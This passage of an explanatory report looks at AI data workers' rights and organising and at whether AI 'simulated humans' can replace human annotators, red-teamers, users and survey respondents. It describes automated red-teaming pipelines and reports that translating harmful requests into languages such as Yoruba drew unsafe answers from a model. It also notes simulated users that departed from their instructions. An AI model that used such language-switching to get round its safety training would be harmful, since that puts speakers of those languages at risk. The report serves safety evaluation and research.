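The directive also allows platforms to verify a worker's identity by comparing a new face scan with one the worker supplied earlier, provided the GDPR permits it. It forbids them from identifying a worker by searching a database of many people's faces. The Outlier complaints could therefore still depend on whether workers' consent was valid.

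EU governments had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. They often miss such deadlines, and people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has acted. Two annotators on the same project could therefore have different rights for some time, depending on where they live.

### What workers have won by organising

US workers on Google's Appen project won a raise, the clearest gain on pay, a year before Google ended the contract. Kenya's Data Labelers Association has brought public attention to low pay and strict secrecy, but this doesn't oblige employers to change either. The collective bargaining rights in Convention 193 will help workers only in countries that ratify it.

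Organising is harder for remote workers than for most other workers. "Data workers don't know each other," the sociologist Milagros Miceli told AlgorithmWatch, while even delivery riders meet on the street. SOMO cites an Intercept Brasil investigation that found that a platform used by Google made workers give up their right to collective legal action.

US labour law gives employees the right to bargain collectively but excludes independent contractors such as freelancers. They may even break competition law if they agree on prices together. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2022, EU competition law does not prevent people who work alone through platforms from negotiating collectively over their working conditions.

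Gains that workers negotiate with a vendor may not last, since the vendor can lose the work to a cheaper competitor. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the manager of Google's rating projects had warned staff to work faster or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project. Workers would have more security if the AI company agreed to minimum pay and conditions that applied to every vendor it used.

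## Can simulated humans replace the people at risk?

A simulated human is an AI model that stands in for a person as an annotator, red-teamer, user or survey respondent. On many labelling tasks, recent models do at least as well as crowdworkers, so companies could spare a lot of people from disturbing material. Simulated humans are less useful for learning what particular people think or finding harms that nobody has listed yet, and people still have to check the models' work.

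### How the four substitutions work

A developer can get AI-written labels by giving a language model the item and the instructions an annotator would have received. For preference data, the developer shows the model two chatbot answers and a written principle, and asks which answer fits the principle better. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices, as with human choices. Anthropic brought the approach to wide attention in 2022 with constitutional AI, which used AI to judge which answer was less harmful and people to judge which was more helpful. People no longer had to make the more disturbing comparisons, but human red-teamers still wrote many of the prompts.

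In automated red-teaming, an attacking model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge model scores the answers for harm. Some systems use several attacking models, according to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published an early version that used one language model to write test questions for another.

A simulated user receives a brief, such as "return these shoes and ask for store credit", and holds a conversation with the assistant that the developer is testing. In the 2000s, researchers used simple rule-based simulated users to improve dialogue systems. Today's versions are language models, and *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes that some developers also use them to train assistants. In that case, the simulated user replaces a human participant in interactive training.

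A model given a persona answers questions as a member of a group. For example, a researcher might tell a model to reply as a retired teacher in a small town and treat the reply as a survey response. In 2022, political scientists gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real American survey respondents and compared its answers with theirs. Companies now sell simulated respondents for market research and product testing.

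### AI labels compared with human ones

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. For each study, 13 language models and three people labelled the same 100 texts using the same instructions, for example deciding whether a text was about taxes. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

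| Tasks | People with each other | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven tasks with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. The researchers also had 165 crowdworkers label 20 texts each, and these workers agreed with the three people less than the recent models did.

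Models and people had trouble with the same texts. On the tasks with higher agreement, models matched a given person on about 89% of texts when the other two people agreed, but on only 66% when those two disagreed. Clearer instructions helped both models and people. After the researchers rewrote one task's instructions, agreement among the people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that.

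The three people were the paper's authors, all doctoral students at Harvard. The results are good evidence that models can apply written instructions to political texts, but weak evidence about how the models' labels compare with those of people from other backgrounds.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) is a more relevant test for feedback workers because it used hate speech. Six crowdworkers labelled whether 5,000 German comments from political parties' TikTok accounts were hostile to immigrants, and GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000. The researchers trained small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on comments that several people had labelled. They scored the classifiers with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed hostility and false alarms.

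Training on the AI labels gave better results than training on human labels for three of the four classifiers. One of the three scored 0.771 with AI labels and 0.726 with human ones. The AI labels cost $28, while the 3,800 human labels used for training cost $316. Much of the advantage came from having more AI labels, since the two sources gave similar results for most classifiers when the researchers used 3,800 labels from each.

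The wording of the task also affected how many comments GPT-5.2 flagged. It flagged 30.2% when asked one broad question about hostility, and 21.8% when asked first whether a comment mentioned immigrants or immigration policy and then whether it portrayed the group negatively.

### Culture and minority views

Good average scores can hide a consistent mistake. GPT-5.2 flagged comments about border control 49 percentage points more often than the crowdworkers did. Qwen3.5, the other model in the study, showed a similar pattern. Neither changing the question nor switching off the model's reasoning fixed the problem. A chatbot or filter trained on these labels could learn to treat an ordinary argument about immigration policy as hatred of immigrants.

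Hakimi and colleagues describe their six crowdworkers as predominantly white and all living in Germany, so a model that matched their labels perfectly might still disagree with the immigrants whom the comments were about. People can also disagree so much that there is no clear standard to match. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that neither people nor models agreed well enough on evaluative language, such as implied praise or criticism, to supply reliable training data. It recommends testing models on every new task.

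### Harms missing from the list

Automated red-teaming is faster and cheaper than human red-teaming, and finds more faults on standard tests. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts this but points out that each test begins with a fixed list of harms. A more powerful search covers the list more thoroughly but doesn't find harms that aren't on it.

In the PLACES project, Rastogi and colleagues report that students in Nigeria flagged an AI-generated picture of a cat's eye as harmful because local people associate cats with witchcraft. Contributors also found images that broke religious norms or ignored local customs in ways that existing lists of harms did not cover. An automated judge would probably have passed the cat's eye picture without information about that association. Lived experience can help with stereotypes too, as Kim and colleagues found with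 graduates of regional universities.

Gaikwad also ran a small test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024. He used software to translate 75 harmful requests from a standard English list into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and to judge the model's answers. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but five to eight in each of the other languages. No Yoruba speaker, for example, checked the Yoruba results.

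This test supports only part of the argument. It shows that an English-only test can miss unsafe behaviour, but all the requests came from an existing list, so it can't show that automation misses whole categories of harm. Also, once a person had thought of testing in Yoruba, software could do the rest on a laptop in about two hours, without anyone having to read the answers.

Developers can also add missing harms to their lists after a product is released, when users report them. But Gaikwad notes that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so harms to people outside that coverage are less likely to appear in them. Users, who never agreed to test anything, also experience these harms before developers add them to the list.

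In 2025 many practitioners did not yet trust the available tools. Ren and colleagues report that 11 of the 15 red-teamers they interviewed had high hopes for automated support but did not rely on it.

### Simulated users are too easy to please

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who dealt with the same AI customer-service agent on 165 tasks, such as booking a flight. The researchers combined six measures into a score out of 100 for how closely each simulator matched people's behaviour, success rates and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

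The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and quietly changed approach when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to complain. They also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale. Four models built to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2 overall, so training a model for this purpose did not guarantee a better simulation.

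Even the people in this study were crowdworkers playing customers. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) criticises the usual design of simulated customers, which fixes their willingness to continue in advance, so they cannot give up and go elsewhere as real customers can. The same flaw would matter more in a test of how a chatbot treats people in distress, some of whom would leave the conversation or take bad advice without arguing.

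Simulators also imitate some groups better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a shopping agent with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among the Americans, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Its success rates with simulated users differed from its rates with the first group by an average of 11.7 percentage points, and from its rates with the second by 20.3. A developer who tested only with simulated users would therefore have had a less accurate picture of how well the agent served speakers of African American Vernacular English.

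Those averages probably overstate the error somewhat. The researchers sorted tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs of each, with three tasks at each level, so some tasks must have landed in the wrong level by luck. But this would affect both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. In a separate comparison on all 115 shopping tasks, switching simulators changed the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

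Checks on simulators can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback than it gave the others. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of four methods for evaluating simulators detected it. *UserProxyBench* reports that the simulated user had departed from its instructions in nearly a quarter of the conversations that counted as successes. A developer who trained an assistant on such conversations would reward it for handling the wrong request.

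### Personas misportray and flatten groups

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested personas for 16 identities, including Black women, non-binary people and people with impaired vision. They recruited 3,200 Americans. Some belonged to a group and answered as members of it, while others wrote what they imagined a member would say. The researchers then checked which set the models' answers resembled more.

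On questions about belonging to a group, the personas of people with impaired vision were closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true of non-binary personas in 16 of 24. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. A sighted person might imagine that this matters to a blind person's politics, even though a blind person may never mention it.

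The paper calls this misportrayal and traces it to the training data. Most online text doesn't state who wrote it, and text that names a group often comes from people outside it. The researchers also found flattening, where a persona's answers vary less than those of real group members. Language models learn to predict likely text, which favours a group's most common view. If 60% of a group preferred one chatbot answer and 40% the other, a persona that always picked the first would never represent the 40%.

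The researchers tested models from 2023, and newer ones may do better. They found no misportrayal when personas did more constrained labelling tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic, because identity made little difference to the answers. They reduced misportrayal by using names associated with a group instead of the group's label, and they reduced flattening by making the model's output more random, but neither method removed the problem. They also accept that simulation may be justified when real participants would have to see distressing content.

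Newer work tries to predict the whole range of answers. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, asked 193 annotators 100 survey questions. Each annotator divided a set of balls among the options to show how likely they were to give each answer, instead of choosing just one. This produced 19,300 sets of probabilities to check a model against.

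The researchers measured error as the share of probability that would have to move for the model's prediction to match the person's. The error was 57% for an untrained model, Qwen3-8B, 40% after ordinary training on single answers, and 27% with their new method, which combines the answers of similar people before training.

This is clear progress, but it depended on real people. The researchers trained the model on 165 annotators' answers and tested it on the other 28, using the same 100 questions. The model therefore learned to predict how new people would answer questions that others had already answered. The test doesn't show how well it would do on a new question, or with a group missing from the training data. Such a model might allow a smaller survey, but it could not yet replace one.

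### A worked example with 100,000 harmful items

Suppose a company has 100,000 harmful items to label and AI settles 90% of them. The remaining 10,000 go to people. The company also wants to know how often members of ten different groups would agree with the AI's labels, to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The number of judgments it needs from each group is

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384$$

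where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, $e$ is the margin of error, and $p$ is the true rate of agreement. The company doesn't know $p$ in advance, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample. Ten groups need about 3,840 judgments. These must come from a random sample of all 100,000 items, because a check on only the leftover items would reveal nothing about the 90,000 that the AI settled.

People now make 13,840 judgments instead of 100,000, a drop of 86%. Their daily exposure to disturbing material depends on which items remain. Suppose 10,000 of the original items are extremely disturbing and each person labels 200 items a day. The AI might have low confidence on many of the disturbing items and pass 4,000 of them to people, or it might identify nearly all of them and pass on only 200.

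| | People label everything | AI passes on 4,000 disturbing items | AI passes on 200 disturbing items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 100,000 | 13,840 | 13,840 |
| Days of work | 500 | 69 | 69 |
| Judgments of extremely disturbing items | 10,000 | 4,384 | 584 |
| Disturbing items per person per day | 20 | 63 | 8 |

In the middle column, total exposure falls by more than half, but each remaining worker sees about three times as many disturbing items a day. Existing studies of moderators don't show whether that would do more harm overall than spreading the items among more people.

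The last column is also plausible, because an item that is hard to classify isn't necessarily disturbing. A video of a beheading is horrible but easy to label. The comments that Hakimi and colleagues' classifiers persistently got wrong included sarcasm about German culture, which is confusing but unlikely to traumatize anyone. A company should therefore measure how disturbing the items left for people are before it assumes that automation has made the job safer.

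The checks also burden some workers more than others. If a group makes up 1% of the workforce, its members would have labelled about 1,000 of the original items. They now label about 100 of the remaining items and make 384 checks, so their work falls by only 52%. If the material is hateful towards that group, the people it targets get the smallest reduction in work.

Even 384 judgments may not be enough. If they all come from four people, they mostly measure those four people's opinions. If a kind of harm appears in one item in 1,000, a sample of 384 has only a 32% chance of including it. A company that wanted the same precision for each of five kinds of harm would need 19,200 judgments, nearly twice the number of items left for people to label.

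### What people would lose

Most of the 500 days of work in the example would disappear. At the rates Hakimi and colleagues paid, and after allowing for the cost of the checks, the client would save about $7,000 and workers would earn about $5,400 less. Sparing people from having to read about child abuse to earn a living is a good reason to automate the work, but it doesn't help those who lose their jobs or, like most of Sama's labellers, have to move to lower-paid projects. The client could give workers notice, severance pay or first claim on safer tasks and still save money if these cost less than $7,000.

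People would also lose some of their say over how AI behaves. Each human comparison has a small influence on a model, while AI comparisons follow principles that the developer usually writes. However, annotators already must follow the developer's instructions, and many never learn what their choices are for. The public could have more influence by helping to write the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. But a vote on principles can't fully replace reactions to real answers, since people may not know they object to something until they see it.

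Mistakes could go unnoticed for longer. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more than 90% confident in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. A company that sends only uncertain cases to people would miss more of the mistakes made by classifiers trained on AI labels. Crowdworkers make unnoticed mistakes too, and Nakamura and colleagues found them less consistent than recent models. But their mistakes are more likely to differ from person to person, whereas one model can repeat the same mistake across 90,000 items. Comparing several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and both models in Hakimi and colleagues' study over-flagged comments about border control.

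Finally, simulations use the words of people who never agreed to be imitated. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulated users trained on real people's conversations with chatbots. They exposed weaknesses in assistants that more cooperative simulators had hidden, so developers have an incentive to build them this way. People who answer a poll know that they are being polled, which weakens the defence a developer might offer that pollsters also generalise from some people to others. And even if the model copies no one in particular, as a developer might also argue, a misleading imitation can harm a group, especially if a company uses it as a reason not to ask the group itself.

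Consent is practical when researchers collect new data. Wang, Chen and Wen told their annotators the purpose of the study, what data they would collect and that people could withdraw. They also paid more than the highest applicable local wage standard. Other projects could add a separate question asking people whether their answers may be used to train a model to respond as people like them would. Getting consent for old conversations and public posts is much harder.

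### When human data comes from AI

The checks in the worked example assume that the people doing them aren't using AI. Crowdwork platforms encourage that assumption. In July 2025 Prolific was advertising "100% human" participants, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025).

The best evidence about Prolific comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used it at least weekly to 712,930 of their submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, 21 workers accounted for 64% of the submissions it contributed to.

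The figure could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could be lower across the platform, since the study included only regular ChatGPT users. More than half of the AI-assisted submissions involved personal or subjective responses, such as preferences or evaluations, which clients most need from a person. Workers were almost always paid for assisted work, including in all 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision was recorded.

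AI use may be much more common on other platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) describe a survey about drones that they ran in the summer of 2025. Based on signs such as pasted text, they suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific of using AI, but over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk sample was small, and they could not confirm their suspicions. They also counted people who seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer, while Sehgal and colleagues counted submissions.

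The share of workers' answers that come from AI could determine whether a company can use those answers to check its AI's labels. Suppose people agree with the labels 70% of the time, and answers that come from AI always match them. If 1% of the answers come from AI, measured agreement rises only to 70.3%. If 80% do, it rises to 94%, and the company would wrongly conclude that its labels reflect human opinion.

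*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) lists the usual countermeasures against annotators' use of AI, including explicit instructions, technical obstacles and doing the annotation in-house. Instructions may be enough on some platforms, since Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to worse data. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which would add to the monitoring that many feedback workers already resent. Their participants had agreed to keystroke recording on a consent form and received full pay even if the researchers suspected them of using AI.

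Some annotators may have a good reason to use AI. A person who has to label descriptions of torture might paste them into a chatbot to avoid reading them. A company that finds this should ask whether the task needs a person and whether workers can safely refuse it.

### Designs that keep human judgment and reduce exposure

The simplest mixed design sends people only the items on which several models disagree. Nakamura and colleagues recommend this, along with a small random sample that people label first to find problems in the instructions. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) tested a similar arrangement for deciding which claims in hate speech were worth fact-checking. When three people labelled the same claims, 73 needed a further human decision. The mixed system sent 53 of those to a person, but not the other 20. A random sample of items on which the models agree would help catch such cases.

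For red-teaming, a person can choose the target while AI writes the attacks. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people test a shopping assistant with and without AI help. One AI agent suggested scenarios, another pointed out possible failures, and a third drafted the report, while people decided what to test and what counted as a failure. With AI help, 14.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 4.0% without it.

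This might reduce the guilt that some red-teamers feel about inventing harmful prompts, although Park and colleagues did not measure it. Participants often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change, so the AI was making some of the decisions that the researchers had meant to leave to people. Asking people to record their own judgment before they see the AI's would make this less likely. The AI's suggestions also narrowed what some people tried next, so each session could begin with unassisted testing.

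People from different communities could concentrate on naming harms that are missing from the list. The Nigerian students needed to explain only once why a cat's eye could be frightening. A developer could then use software to generate and screen hundreds of similar pictures, and show the students a small sample to check that the software had applied their explanation correctly. The students would see far fewer disturbing images, and should be paid for the idea as well as for the images they check.

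Simulated users are most useful before people get involved. A developer can run thousands of simulated conversations to find obvious faults, fix them, and then invite a smaller number of consenting people to try the safer version. If the simulated users are too polite, people will encounter some problems that the simulation missed, so they need the same warnings and right to stop as they would without the simulation.

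A company can use the time that automation saves to spread out the disturbing items that only people can judge. In the middle column of the worked example, each person sees 63 extremely disturbing items a day. The company could cap that at 20, the original level, and fill the rest of the day with milder work at the same pay. The 4,384 disturbing judgments would then take about 219 days of work instead of 69, still less than half the original 500.
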